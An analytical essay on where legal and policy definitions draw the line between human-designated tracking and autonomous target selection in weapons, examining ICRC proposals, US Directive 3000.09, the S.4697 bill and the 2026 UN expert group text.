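How long a judgement stays valid depends on the place. If people come close to the lorry at random, once every 10 minutes on average, the chance that somebody arrives during the gap is about 1.7 per cent for a 10-second gap and 18 per cent for a 2-minute gap. Beside a market, where people might come past every 20 seconds on average, the chances are 39 per cent and more than 99 per cent. On a track where somebody passes once a day, the chance is only about 0.1 per cent even for the 2-minute gap.

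Finding the right lorry again confirms that it is the same vehicle, but not that it is still a proper target. To establish that, a person has to see the new picture or the software has to recognise the relevant change, and the ICRC doubts that sensors can reliably interpret signs such as surrender. If the link returns in time, the operator can check both the lorry's identity and whether it is still a proper target in one look.

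The law requires an attacker to cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes apparent that the target isn't a military objective or that the civilian harm would be excessive. Such facts may never become apparent to an operator who has no picture of the target. The ICRC argues that instructions given before the attack aren't a sufficient precaution on their own. The law may require the attacker to use a weapon that lets a person intervene, if using it is feasible and would reduce civilian harm. This argument could favour a fibre-optic drone, whose operator can keep watching until impact, over one that finishes the attack on its own.

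### Proposed limits, and the trouble with a single figure

The ICRC wants a treaty to ban autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or that target people. For the rest, it proposes limits on:

- the type of target, which would have to be a military objective by nature
- how long the weapon operates and over what area
- the scale of use, including how many targets the weapon can engage
- the situation, so that no civilians or civilian objects are present.

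It also calls for people to be able to supervise the weapon and deactivate it in time, where feasible. It gives no number of seconds, kilometres or engagements. The December 2025 draft from the CCW GGE on LAWS, the United Nations expert group, also names types of target, duration, geographical scope and number of engagements, but gives no figures. None of this is binding yet. Anews reports that the ICRC regretted the lack of an immediate mandate for treaty negotiations after the November conference.

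These proposals may not cover the marked lorry. In the ICRC's view, "locking on" to a target defined beforehand doesn't by itself make a weapon autonomous. That description fits tracking the lorry while it is in view, and probably after a very short gap. After 2 minutes out of sight, however, the software is close to searching for a type of target. A limit on time out of sight would therefore be as useful in a rule on tracking as in a rule on autonomous weapons, because it would set when the original designation expires.

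The limit on target type makes some identity errors less serious. If a tracker slips from one enemy tank to another, it is still following a military objective. The ICRC contrasts this with a weapon meant for utility trucks that soldiers have taken over. Similar trucks full of fleeing civilians could trigger that weapon. Earlier drafts by the expert group restricted autonomous weapons to targets that are military objectives by nature. The group's July 2026 draft report omitted this restriction, and in August the ICRC asked the group to restore it.

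A single time limit would suit some places much better than others. The densities in this table are illustrative, and the speed is again 15 metres per second in any direction.

| Setting | Similar vehicles per km² | Lookalikes after 10 seconds | Lookalikes after 2 minutes | Time until 0.1 lookalikes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Desert | 0.1 | 0.007 | 1 | 38 seconds |
| Open country with traffic | 20 | 1.4 | 204 | 2.7 seconds |
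| City | 200 | 14 | 2,036 | 0.8 seconds |

A 10-second limit would stop an attack in the desert while the risk of confusion was still tiny, but would permit one in the city with 14 lookalikes around. The ICRC writes that relevant changes are likelier and larger when the area is bigger, the duration is longer and the situation is more dynamic. This is a reason to vary the limit, although the ICRC doesn't argue against fixed figures.

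A strong advantage of fixed limits on time or distance is that nobody has to estimate anything under pressure. A commander who wants to attack may assume that a road is emptier than it is. The ICRC cites a 1907 treaty on sea mines as a precedent for design rules that make a weapon harmless once its user loses control. The treaty required unanchored mines to become harmless within an hour after their user lost control of them, whether they were in a busy strait or an empty ocean.

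The two approaches can work together. A treaty could set a maximum time that no weapon may exceed, and commanders could be required to set a shorter time for each mission according to traffic, weather and the presence of civilians. But armed forces might treat the maximum as permission to use the full time. The ICRC says a self-deactivation mechanism doesn't in itself fulfil the duty to take all feasible precautions, and the same should be true of a timer.

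### What a timer or a boundary can enforce

A weapon can enforce some of these limits with only an onboard clock, counter or map, but enforcing others requires its software to recognise what is in the image.

| Limit | What could enforce it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Time since the tracker lost the target | A timer | It doesn't start if the software misses the loss |
| Time since a person last confirmed the target | A timer that a new confirmation resets | The facts can change before the time runs out |
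| Distance from the last confirmed position, or a fixed operating area | A boundary | Lookalikes and civilians may be inside |
| Number of engagements | A counter | Weapons that act together need a shared count |
| Type of target | Recognition software, or a person | Both can misidentify an object |
| No civilians present | A person, or sensors that can detect civilians | People may arrive after the last check |

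A timer that starts when the tracker loses the target is the most precise, but it would never have started in the Maverick that flew over a tank in 1998, because the tracker registered no loss. A weapon could therefore run a second timer from the last human confirmation, which would work even if the tracker failed to detect a loss. The second timer would also limit how old the human's judgement can get when the tracker is following the right lorry but the link is down.

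A boundary without a timer can seem safer than it is. Suppose the weapon may attack only within 150 metres of where the lorry disappeared. The expected number of lookalikes then stays at 1.4 however long the gap lasts. But if the lorry drove straight on for 2 minutes, it is 1.8 km away, and any green lorry inside the boundary is the wrong one. The weapon also has to know its own position to apply a boundary, which is harder when an enemy jams satellite navigation, whereas a clock keeps running.

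A rule also has to specify what the weapon does when the designation expires. A small drone may be able to hover, but a missile flying at 150 metres per second covers 1.5 km in 10 seconds, so it has to destroy itself, disarm or steer towards ground that somebody chose beforehand. Where supervision isn't feasible, the ICRC wants autonomous weapons to have an effective self-destruction or self-neutralisation mechanism.

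## The line in United States policy: Directive 3000.09

US Department of Defense Directive 3000.09 already has a general rule for weapons that keep operating after the operator's decision. If a weapon can't complete an attack within the time and area that its commander and operator intended, it must end the attack or obtain further input from an operator. The 2012 version of the directive, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, limited only the time. The 2023 revision added the area, but neither version gives a figure.

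The directive also contains the official U.S. distinction between a weapon that engages targets a person has selected and one that selects its own. The directive is internal policy and binds only the department. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Policy on Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) explains that the definitions depend mainly on the operator's role in selecting and engaging targets, and much less on the weapon's sophistication.

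### "Can select" and "is intended to"

The 2023 version defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, "once activated, can select and engage targets ...". A weapon that meets this definition is still autonomous if an operator watches it and can override it. The 2012 definition used the phrase "human operator". Human Rights Watch (2023) noted that the word "human" had been removed, but that the 2023 glossary defines an operator as a person, so the meaning is the same.

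A semi-autonomous weapon system "is intended to only engage individual targets or specific target groups" that an operator has selected. Such a weapon may still do a great deal by itself. On the road with the tank, the two lorries and the bus, it may:

- acquire, track and identify potential targets, for example by finding all four vehicles and labelling them
- cue potential targets to the operator, for example by putting a box round each
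- prioritise the targets that the operator has selected
- time the shot
- home in on a selected target.

The list isn't exhaustive, but in every case the operator must keep control over the decision to select targets. The machine may therefore carry out every step except choosing the lorry.

The directive defines an autonomous weapon by what it can do, and a semi-autonomous weapon by what its owners intend. Taken literally, both definitions fit a missile that can search for lorries but that its owners intend to fire only at lorries somebody has picked out.

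The department's definition of target selection doesn't remove the overlap. In 2012 it was the "determination" that a target "is to be engaged", which describes a decision. In 2023 it became the "identification" of a target for engagement. But the directive also allows the machine to identify potential targets, so the distinction now depends largely on whether a target is still only "potential" when the software identifies it. If the software puts a box round one lorry and an operator presses "yes" two seconds later, the lorry was a potential target until the press, and the weapon is semi-autonomous. The directive sets no minimum time for the operator's decision.

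The 2023 revision also defined "specific target group" for the first time, as a discrete group, such as a particular formation of enemy tanks, rather than a general class of targets or a particular model of tank. Scharre (2023), who led the working group that drafted the 2012 version, considers this the most significant clarification in the new text, because the undefined term had caused considerable confusion (*DoD Autonomous Weapons Policy*). Under the new definition, a weapon instructed only to find lorries anywhere along the road doesn't qualify as semi-autonomous. The definition doesn't settle whether a seventh vehicle that joins a group of six becomes part of the target group.

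### The acquisition-basket clause

A separate clause in the directive covers homing munitions that lock on after launch and rely on tactics, techniques and procedures to "maximize the probability that the only targets within the seeker's acquisition basket" are ones an operator has selected. The 2012 version of the directive had an almost identical clause.

That wording classes the missile as semi-autonomous because of how the crew aims and times the shot, and it doesn't describe the missile itself. The missile can qualify without a data link, a picture of the chosen target, or software that could distinguish that target from another of the same type. The clause is consistent with Scharre and Horowitz's view that a pilot who fires into an empty patch of sky has chosen the target, which is unsurprising because Scharre helped draft the directive.

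Identical weapons can fall into either category, depending on how they are used. CNAS (2021), a Washington think tank, describes the Mk-24 "Fido", an early American homing torpedo that was dropped from aircraft and first saw combat in May 1943. It detected German submarines with hydrophones and homed in on the sound. Suppose a crew watches one submarine dive and drops the torpedo next to it, with no other vessel for miles. Under the clause, the torpedo is semi-autonomous, because a person selected that submarine and the crew dropped the torpedo where it could detect nothing else. If another crew drops an identical torpedo into a strait at night because enemy submarines often pass through, that torpedo is an autonomous weapon, because nobody has selected a submarine.

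The phrase "maximize the probability" also sets no minimum. Suppose two crews can each make the basket no smaller than a square about 220 metres wide, and similar vehicles are scattered at random. The chance that the basket contains no similar vehicle is about 99.5 per cent in a desert with one such vehicle per 10 square kilometres, and about 37 per cent in open country with 20 per square kilometre. Both crews seem to satisfy the clause because they have made the probability as high as they can, even though the basket in open country probably contains a similar vehicle. A careful commander would refuse that shot, and the directive's general duty of care and the law of war both give reasons to refuse it, but the missile would still count as semi-autonomous.

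The clause applies only to the moment when the seeker switches on. If another lorry drives into the basket a second later and the missile hits it, the classification doesn't change.

The directive excludes munitions that an operator guides manually, and gives laser-guided ones as an example. If American forces used Dual Mode Brimstone, a missile guided by laser all the way to the target might therefore fall outside the policy. The policy would cover the same missile in radar mode, classing it as semi-autonomous or autonomous depending on what the crew knew about the search area.

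### When the link fails

In 2012 the department required semi-autonomous weapons on unmanned platforms to be designed so that, if communications were degraded or lost, they would not select and engage any target that an authorised human operator hadn't already selected. A drone whose pilot had marked the first lorry could continue towards it after jamming cut the link, as drones with the Ukrainian terminal guidance modules do. If the link failed before the pilot had marked anything, the drone could not select and attack a lorry itself.

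The 2023 version no longer contains this rule. The department gives no reason in the text, and Scharre doesn't mention the omission in his commentary, which covers only the changes he finds most significant. Other provisions may preserve much of the rule's effect. A drone intended to search for targets after losing its link has an autonomous mode, and under the new text any such mode normally leads to a review by senior officials. The general limits on time and area still apply.

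The omission matters most for behaviour that nobody intended. Suppose a drone's software restarts its search after every dropout because the programmers never considered that case. The 2012 rule specifically required designers to prevent this. Under the current definition, the drone could still count as semi-autonomous, since no one intended it to choose targets. The department does require designers to reduce the probability and consequences of failures, and lists degraded communications among the causes, so testing should catch the fault. But this general duty only requires them to reduce the risk to an acceptable level.

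### What a programme gains by staying semi-autonomous

The Congressional Research Service points out that US policy doesn't prohibit autonomous weapons, contrary to a number of news reports. War on the Rocks likewise says that Pentagon officials, think tanks and world leaders often cite a requirement that the policy doesn't contain. The main consequence of classifying a weapon as autonomous is that it needs extra approval.

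Three senior officials have to approve an autonomous weapon before formal development, and three have to approve it again before forces receive it. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part both times. Among other things, they verify that the design lets people exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", that it accounts for risks to non-targets and that lawyers have reviewed it. The directive exempts:

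- semi-autonomous weapons without any mode in which they are intended to function as autonomous ones
- supervised autonomous weapons that defend bases or crewed vehicles, ships and aircraft against sudden or massed attacks, if they target only equipment
- supervised autonomous weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles or vessels, again against equipment only
- autonomous weapons that apply only non-lethal, non-kinetic force to equipment, such as some forms of electronic attack.

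The exemption for defending uncrewed vehicles and vessels is new. Scharre notes that the department can now put a supervised defensive system on an uncrewed ship without the special approval this previously required. The deputy secretary can also waive the senior review in cases of urgent military need. In 2012 three officials had to request a waiver together, but Scharre reads the 2023 text as allowing any one of the officials it names to request one alone.

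A programme office that can describe its weapon as semi-autonomous avoids two rounds of approval at the top of the department. This is a useful incentive if the office responds by leaving out the search function. But the office could also keep the function and write procedures under which crews fire only at targets they have selected. Either approach can qualify for the exemption, because it depends on intended use. The procedures are much easier to change later than the software is to remove.

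The 2023 revision makes it harder to exempt a weapon from senior review on paper. A weapon with both semi-autonomous and autonomous modes now needs that review, and acquisition officials have to document why they consider a weapon exempt. Scharre compares this to adding a box for programmes to tick, where previously nobody had to ask the question. A software update that made an existing semi-autonomous weapon autonomous would also require review, so the department couldn't treat the "software configuration" that FLIR advertises as a routine upgrade. Advocates and experts told Breaking Defense that the revision mainly clarified the process and imposed no major new limitations.

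This approach is harder to apply to a missile that flies to a point and switches on its seeker, because the missile may have no separate autonomous mode to declare. The crew over the submarine and the crew over the strait both use the torpedo's only mode. Here the directive relies on commanders, who need specific approval to use a weapon in a way that falls outside the exemptions. If the department had approved the torpedo only as a semi-autonomous weapon, the night drop into the strait would break the policy without any change to the weapon.

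### Attempts to redraw the line in 2026

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered the Secretary of War, the administration's name for the defence secretary, to issue an updated directive within 90 days and review it every year. EPIC's *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) dates the memorandum to 5 June, so the deadline was 3 September. It is unclear whether the department has issued the update. By law, the secretary must notify the defence committees of Congress within 30 days of any change to the directive and explain the reasons.

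Three days after the memorandum, Senator Schiff introduced S.4697, the *Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act of 2026* (U.S. Senate, 2026). The bill would put much of the directive into law, including its definition of a specific target group. It went to the Armed Services Committee. Several of the bill's changes to the directive would move the line between tracking a human-designated target and machine target selection.

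| | Directive, 2012 | Directive, 2023 | S.4697 as introduced |
|---|---|---|---|
| An autonomous weapon can, by itself | Select and engage targets | Select and engage targets | Identify, select or engage targets |
| Missiles that lock on after launch | Semi-autonomous if procedures make it as likely as possible that only chosen targets are in the basket | The same | No separate clause |
| Lost communications | Semi-autonomous weapons on unmanned platforms may not select new targets | No specific rule | A rule for both autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons on unmanned platforms |
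| Semi-autonomous weapons are exempt from senior review if | People intend to use them as semi-autonomous weapons | They have no mode intended to be autonomous | They have no capability to function autonomously |

Read literally, the word "or" in the bill's definition makes a missile that follows a lorry chosen by a gunner autonomous, because the missile engages the lorry without further intervention. A drone that only draws boxes for its operator would also be autonomous, because it identifies targets, although the bill lists identifying potential targets among the things a semi-autonomous weapon may do. Almost every homing missile would then have the "capability to function as an autonomous weapon system", so hardly any could use the exemption for semi-autonomous weapons.

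The drafters probably meant something narrower, since another part of the same definition refers to weapons that "select and engage". The bill's requirements also cover only weapons that use artificial intelligence to generate, prioritise, recommend or engage targets. They would probably apply to a tracker based on a neural network but not to Maverick's contrast tracker.

The capability test would make more sense if it used the directive's phrase "select and engage". A drone that could find and attack a lorry on its own would then need a senior review even if its operators always confirmed the target, because the test ignores their habits and orders. Relying on procedures would no longer avoid the review. The test would also cover many missiles that the acquisition-basket clause now exempts, and the bill doesn't explain how they should be treated.

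The bill's rule on lost communications also has a drafting problem. A weapon that loses contact may not attack "individual targets, specific target groups, or general classes or specific types of targets" that an operator hasn't previously selected. On a strict reading, an operator must have selected the particular lorry the weapon attacks. But because the rule mentions types, a manufacturer could argue that an operator who chose "lorries" before the link failed had selected all of them. Deleting the words about classes and types would prevent that argument.

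A Just Security article argues for keeping the directive's definitions and tightening them. It says the department should clarify how tightly bounded a specific target group must be and where software agents that plan attacks would fit. If such agents are used, the weapon could be the wrong thing to examine. Suppose planning software proposes a lorry as a target, an officer accepts the plan, and a simple missile follows the lorry. The missile is plainly semi-autonomous, but the planning software has done most of the target selection.

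### Judgement in use, and who can check it

The case for a line based on human judgement is that it follows a real difference between attacks. The crew that watched a submarine dive knew what it was attacking, and the crew over the strait didn't. A line based on hardware would treat both drops alike and would have to move whenever seekers improved. The department's core definitions, by contrast, have lasted since 2012, through most of the development of modern image recognition. The Congressional Research Service explains that "human judgment" here means broad involvement in deciding how, when, where and why to use the weapon, and doesn't require manual control of it. That puts the responsibility on people who can find out what else is in the area, which a missile designer can't do years in advance.

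Critics can reply that outsiders cannot observe most of this. Just Security writes that some weapons can already operate fully autonomously, but forces field them as semi-autonomous "by doctrine and policy alone". Its account of the Kargu-2, a Turkish strike drone, illustrates the difficulty. A 2021 United Nations report described the possible use of the Kargu-2 in Libya against convoys and retreating fighters without a data connection to an operator, which led some analysts to call the drone fully autonomous. The manufacturer, STM, disputes this and says a human operator performs its precision strikes. Settling the dispute requires knowing what an operator did on a particular day, not just which model of drone was used.

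The acquisition-basket clause is even harder to check. An investigator would need to know which target the crew had in mind, how large the basket was, what else was in it and what the crew knew about the traffic. Armed forces have good reasons to keep the procedures involved secret, and they can change them overnight without modifying the weapon.

This objection is much stronger against a treaty than against the directive. The department can read its own orders and test records, and the June memorandum continues that approach. Nguyen and Horowitz's *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved* discusses how the memorandum places accountability within the military chain of command, not with external regulators. Under a treaty, a foreign government would have to accept the department's description of how its crews use a missile.

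Congress is due to receive an annual report on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons until the end of 2029, and the department must notify it of any waiver. But the report would presumably omit any weapon that officials had classified as semi-autonomous, so Congress couldn't use it to find out that a weapon had been wrongly classified that way.

S.4697 would help by requiring records of target selection data, the system's decision logic and the operator's actions, detailed enough for a review after an attack. Such records could establish whether anybody had marked the lorry. Reviewers checking a missile that locked on after launch would also need a record of what its seeker detected when it switched on. Many missiles destroy that information on impact unless they have transmitted it first.

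## The line in the United Nations text of 2026 and the idea of target profiles

The American directive sorts weapons by what an operator has selected. In a 2019 paper on target profiles, Richard Moyes of Article 36, a British organisation that works for limits on weapons, started instead from what triggers the use of force. The ICRC used much the same idea in its 2021 position on autonomous weapons.

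A target profile is the set of sensor readings that a weapon treats as a target and that triggers force. An anti-vehicle mine's profile is very simple, just enough weight on a pressure plate. Harpy's is a library of radar signals, and SPICE-250 uses learned shapes in its recognition mode. On this account, a weapon is autonomous if, after a person activates it, a match between its sensor input and its profile triggers the strike. Because the profile describes a kind of object, the user doesn't know exactly what the weapon will strike, where or when.

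People lay anti-tank mines to hit tanks, but a full bus may press just as hard on the plate. A target profile usually fits more objects than the people who chose it had in mind. Engineers can test how many more, much more easily than they can test what a pilot had in mind, because they have to store the profile somewhere, as a weight, a library or a trained model with a cut-off.

### A click, a lost lorry and a search

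Suppose an operator touches the first of the two green lorries on the road. The tracker stores a picture of it and compares every new frame with that picture. The picture comes from one particular lorry that a person has marked, and the lorry's last position ties each new match to the same vehicle, though a literal reader might still call the picture a profile. The operator knows what the weapon will strike and, to within some seconds and metres, when and where. This fits the ICRC's view that locking on to a predefined target doesn't by itself make a weapon autonomous.

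Then both lorries disappear behind trees for two minutes. When one comes out, the last recorded position does little to show which it is, and the stored picture fits either. The software will now resume the attack if it detects anything that looks like a green lorry of that make. The operator no longer knows which lorry the weapon will hit, or where or when. The stored picture now works as a target profile, although nobody has changed the code or a setting.

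A missile that searches along the road for vehicles matching a stored lorry template is easy to classify, because it has a target profile from the start and nobody has marked a vehicle.

The word "exactly" is hard to apply in borderline cases. A Javelin gunner doesn't know exactly when the missile will hit, or exactly where if the tank keeps driving. Someone who fires a searching missile into a stretch of desert with a single tank in it does know what it will hit, even though a target profile triggers the strike. A rule based on this account would have to specify which of the three things (what, where and when) the user may be uncertain about, and how uncertain. Diplomats in Geneva ran into the same problem when they tried to add the "when" to their text.

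### How paragraph 25 took shape

Paragraph 25 of the expert group's report describes what counts as a lethal autonomous weapon system. In the United Nations' transcript of a preparatory meeting, *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, the group's chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, said that the group adopted the report by consensus on 4 September 2026. The Express Tribune's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that 128 countries agreed. The UN's disarmament office lists the report as document CCW/GGE.1/2026/3 (UNODA, 2026).

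The UN produces its transcripts of these meetings by speech recognition and doesn't treat them as official records, so they need careful reading. On 31 August, Mexico read out a sentence meant to exclude certain weapons, but the transcript apparently omits the word "not", which reverses the meaning.

The group had argued for two years over its list of verbs. It dropped "identify" in May 2025, leaving "select and engage", and restored the word that December, according to Sari's article for the Lieber Institute. At the September 2025 session, delegations discussed wording from the ICRC on these functions, according to Reaching Critical Will.

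Over the same period, the sentence on what people do beforehand became two. In the December draft, the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), a system still counted as autonomous if a human operator had set "the parameters of the target(s)". This covers the missile with the lorry template, because someone chose the template. But a person who marks one lorry has arguably also set parameters, though very narrow ones, and the two cases weren't separated until the next version.

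| Stage | What the system does | What people have settled |
|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | It "can identify, select, and engage" a target without intervention by an operator | Setting target parameters doesn't take a system out |
| June 2026 | The same three verbs | Determining a set of potential targets, or their characteristics, doesn't take a system out, but determining the specific target does |
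| 31 August 2026, revised by the chair | Its components "operate together to" do all three, "with lethal force" | People must determine the specific target or "specific group of targets", and "the moment of engagement" |
| 4 September 2026, hours before adoption | It "is capable of" all three | The chair explains "specific group of targets" for the record |

The first sentence of subparagraph (a) covers weapons that search for targets, and the second excludes weapons whose target a human has chosen. Nearly all the argument about the line in the final week concerned the second sentence.

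### One convoy or every lorry

At the end of August the chair proposed adding "specific" before "group of targets". The ICRC wanted "group of specific targets" instead, and Panama, Colombia, Bangladesh and Switzerland were among those that agreed, according to the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), a transcript of the debate on 31 August. Bangladesh said that under the wording "specific group" the system might still pick individual targets within a broader category, whereas "specific targets" means that a person has determined each one.

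The chair replied that he had chosen the order deliberately. If every member of the group is an individual target, the word "group" adds nothing, and the text could refer to a "specific target or targets". Mexico proposed that wording, and Austria and Switzerland said they preferred it to the chair's version.

The two wordings differ in whether the group of targets is closed or open. Under Mexico's wording, an operator who wants to attack six vehicles has to choose those six specifically. The chair's wording also excludes a weapon if the operator has chosen the convoy as a whole without looking at each vehicle in it.

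The next morning, according to the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026) transcript for 1 September, Norway said it understood the description to exclude two kinds of weapon. One is sent against a single, highly individual target, such as the vehicle with a certain number plate. The other is sent against a single group whose members are together in space and time, such as "that convoy of enemy tanks moving down that road", and nobody needs to have singled out the individual tanks. On Norway's understanding, if the operator has chosen combatants A, B and C in different parts of the battlefield, the weapon still counts as autonomous, however precisely the operator has identified each of them.

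That result seems backwards, because the operator chose A, B and C individually but did not choose the third tank in the convoy that way. The result also depends on how weapons are counted. If three missiles were sent against A, B and C, and each missile counted as a separate system, each would have one individual target and would not be covered.

The chair didn't adopt Norway's condition that the members of a group be close together. According to the United Nations transcript, he put on record on 4 September his understanding that a specific group is one the attackers have chosen themselves, such as a formation they have picked out. A category within which the system determines which objects to attack is not a specific group, and doesn't exclude the system. A list of A, B and C seems to count as a specific group.

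The distinction works well in clear cases, such as "the four vehicles now passing the bridge", which is a formation, and "lorries on this road", which is a category. It is less useful for Brimstone at Sebha, where the crews had a closed group in mind but the missiles' instructions described an open one. Both halves of the chair's explanation therefore fit the same salvo. He added that the two sentences must be read consistently, but this doesn't establish whether the crew's knowledge or the missile's instructions should count.

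The explanation doesn't cover vehicles that join a group later, either. Bangladesh's wording would exclude a bus that joined the convoy later, because nobody had determined that the bus was a target. The term "specific group" could be read as including or excluding the bus.

### Adding the moment of engagement

Several states feared that the second sentence would exclude weapons that wait before attacking. Ireland argued that an operator's assessment of a target degrades the longer the system operates and the further it travels, the problem of an ageing designation described earlier. Brazil had proposed that people also be required to determine the moment and circumstances of the attack. The chair's revised text adopted part of this proposal with the words "and the moment of engagement". He had in mind systems that lie dormant for a long time after someone has set their targets.

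Delegates then disagreed about which way the addition would move the line. Türkiye said it would bring more weapons in, Pakistan welcomed it for the same reason, and Nigeria and Belgium worried that it would let more weapons out. If "and" has its ordinary meaning, Türkiye and Pakistan were right:

*before: a capable system is outside if people determine the target*

*after: a capable system is outside if people determine the target and the moment*

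An exclusion with two conditions is harder to meet than one with only the first. Nigeria and Belgium would be right only if settling the moment alone were enough.

But the added words covered many weapons. The United Kingdom pointed out that nobody determines the precise moment of engagement for mines, loitering munitions or even precision-guided munitions. Singapore mentioned missiles and torpedoes, whose targets move after launch. India mentioned cruise missiles, and Türkiye mentioned fire-and-forget weapons. A Javelin missile fired at a tank the gunner had chosen would have counted as an autonomous weapon, because the gunner can't set the exact moment of impact. Israel wanted the words deleted, arguing that once people have determined the target, they have already made the critical judgement.

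Delegations proposed several replacements. The table shows how each would probably treat a missile fired at a marked tank and a weapon left near a depot for weeks to wait for one listed vehicle.

| Added condition | Proposed by | Missile at a marked tank | Weapon waiting for weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| People determine "the moment of engagement" | Chair | Autonomous, if "moment" is strict | Autonomous |
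| People determine the "circumstances of engagement" | United Kingdom | Usually outside, since the crew can see the scene at launch | Autonomous, since nobody can know the scene weeks ahead |
| People determine "the timing of the attack" | United States | Outside | Outside if a planned period of weeks counts as timing |
| People "take into account the anticipated circumstances of the attack" | Singapore | Outside | Outside if someone considered them |

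The British wording divides these two weapons best. Singapore objected that a commander can only anticipate circumstances, not determine them, since the weather may turn and the enemy may move. That objection to the verb is fair, but Singapore's own wording only requires thinking about the circumstances, which every commander should do before any attack, so it would hardly narrow the exclusion. Bangladesh noticed a similar weakness in the chair's version. If a broad time window is enough to "determine" the moment, the system can still choose when to strike within it.

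India would have left the whole matter to later paragraphs of the report, which deal with limits on duration and area. China suggested that the moment "may also be taken into account", depending on the operation, which would have made considering it optional.

The chair didn't mention timing or circumstances when he recorded his understandings on 4 September, so his statement doesn't show whether any of these clauses survived. Without such a clause, the weapon tracking the lorry behind the trees stays outside the description however long the lorry is out of sight, because an operator once determined a specific target. This remains true even if the tracker picks up the wrong lorry. But on the target-profile account, the same weapon becomes autonomous when its stored picture no longer distinguishes the two lorries.

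### A recognition function that is switched off

India had proposed "designed to" in place of "can". China wanted to limit the description to systems "designed primarily to cause death to persons". It gave the example of a system that mainly marks or lights up targets but might kill someone in extreme circumstances. The chair replied that the German 88-millimetre anti-aircraft gun had turned out to be very effective against tanks. He argued that people use weapons for purposes their designers never had in mind, and that intentions aren't always clear.

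His revised text of 31 August nevertheless left out "can". Ireland warned that components that "operate together to" identify, select and engage might be read to mean components designed for that purpose. The United Kingdom, Russia, the United States and Pakistan also wanted "can" back, while Israel preferred the text without it. By 4 September the wording was "is capable of". The chair stated for the record that these words apply to everything that follows them, and that the characterisation doesn't depend on a system's purpose or primary function.

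Capability also narrows the gap that the third verb leaves for a machine choosing between lorries that people have already identified. The argument that such a machine identifies nothing fails if its software could have identified the lorries. The argument still holds for a weapon that can't tell a lorry from a bus and only chooses between two marked shapes.

A drone may have a target lock and a full set of recognition software, like the one FLIR offers, but its owner may have switched off the function that starts an attack without a pilot. Under the capability wording alone, this drone still seems to fit the description, just as a rifle with its safety catch on is still capable of firing.

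That reading gets weaker the more work it takes to make the function run. The owner might have to buy a licence key from the maker. An engineer might have to load a recognition model that isn't on the drone, or write the link between the detector and the steering and then test it for months. The chair's recorded understanding doesn't cover such cases. If "capable" includes whatever an update could add, almost any drone with a camera and a modern processor qualifies. If it covers only the drone's current configuration, the answer depends on a menu setting that a state can change later.

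I expect most disputes to fall between these two readings, but they matter less during an attack than they seem to, because the second sentence of subparagraph (a) excludes a system "when" people have determined the specific target. The exclusion therefore depends on how people use the system. If a pilot marks the first lorry, the drone is outside the description for that attack, even if it carries recognition software. The same drone falls inside the description if it goes off to search the road.

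This brings the text close to the American position. In *Agenda item 5(b)* (2020), a statement to the same expert group, the United States classed a missile that can select tanks by itself as semi-autonomous if an operator fires it at an identified tank, and as autonomous if the operator sends it to loiter over an area. Czechia argued similarly in August 2026 that classification should depend on what people do in a given operation as well as on the system's technical architecture.

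One garbled passage in the transcript of 4 September could support a stricter view, because the chair seems to say that any system with the capability falls inside whenever someone uses it. Taken literally, this would leave the second sentence covering only weapons that can't select targets. Those are outside already, so the sentence would be pointless. The chair had just been discussing the effects of weapons, so he more likely meant that a system capable of lethal force still counts if a particular strike only damages an object.

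Capability should matter most before an attack. In a factory or on a test range, nobody has yet chosen a target, so the exclusion has nothing to apply to. Whether a state must carry out the legal review that the report describes would then depend on what the drone can do. This is an inference from the wording, and a state could object that it buys the drone only for pilots who mark their targets.

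The components don't have to be in the same weapon. The chair replaced "functionally integrated" with "operate together", and Pakistan accepted the change on the understanding that it covers parts spread over separate units. A missile with a plain tracker could thus be part of an autonomous system if a detector on a ground computer sends it a target without a person's approval. Australia understood that the text wasn't meant to cover software that only supplies information for a decision. The same detector would be permitted if a person had to approve each target before the computer sent it.

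### The argument for drawing the line at the specific target

In a working paper for the final session, the ICRC (2026) defended the whole paragraph. It called the characterisation "workable and principled" and asked states not to weaken it or reduce its scope, since every later provision depends on it. In the debate over "specific", the ICRC wanted to keep the exclusion small.

Sari gives a legal reason for the exclusion. On his account, people can finish verifying a target before launch only if they have already picked it out; otherwise, part of the verification is left to the machine. The boundary in subparagraph (a) therefore separates cases where people can complete the verification before launch from cases where the machine must do some of it. That is a better reason for a boundary than the state of seeker technology in a given year.

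He would have gone back to two verbs, "select and engage", with selecting understood to include identifying, so that a token human contribution to one function couldn't take a system outside the description. People always do some of the identifying, he argues, because they choose the type of target, build the profile and set the confidence that a match must reach. He adds that selection isn't a single act that belongs wholly to a person or a machine. He also rejects versions that join the verbs with "or". A system that identifies and engages while people do all the selecting only attacks targets they have preselected, and the second sentence already excludes it.

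His argument supports Mexico's wording better than the chair's. If the operator has checked and listed six vehicles, people have assessed each one legally, and software that divides the vehicles among the weapons doesn't change those assessments. But if the operator has designated only "that convoy", nobody has checked whether the fourth vehicle is an ambulance. The words "specific group of targets" exempt that attack too, although the duty he relies on hasn't been met for every vehicle in the convoy.

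Sari's line is also less useful once a tracker has lost its target. Suppose a person fully verified one lorry, but the weapon is now diving at another. The line would require the tracker to stay on the vehicle the person chose. Whether it does depends on the engineering and can't be determined from the moment of launch.

A weapon outside the characterisation in paragraph 25 is exempt only from the additional measures for autonomous weapons, such as limits on duration, area and the number of engagements. France stressed that international humanitarian law still governs such a weapon, so a Javelin crew must still verify its target and weigh the harm to civilians.

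### What the consensus left open

Consensus meant that no state objected, but some states joined it with long reservations. Türkiye stated for the record that the text creates no new obligations and that "must" in it refers only to duties a state already has. In its view, the references to control and human judgement don't require constant direct control in every phase of a weapon's use. It also said that the group's work should not be a step towards a binding treaty or the basis for one, and that nobody should read the report as requiring states to share source code.

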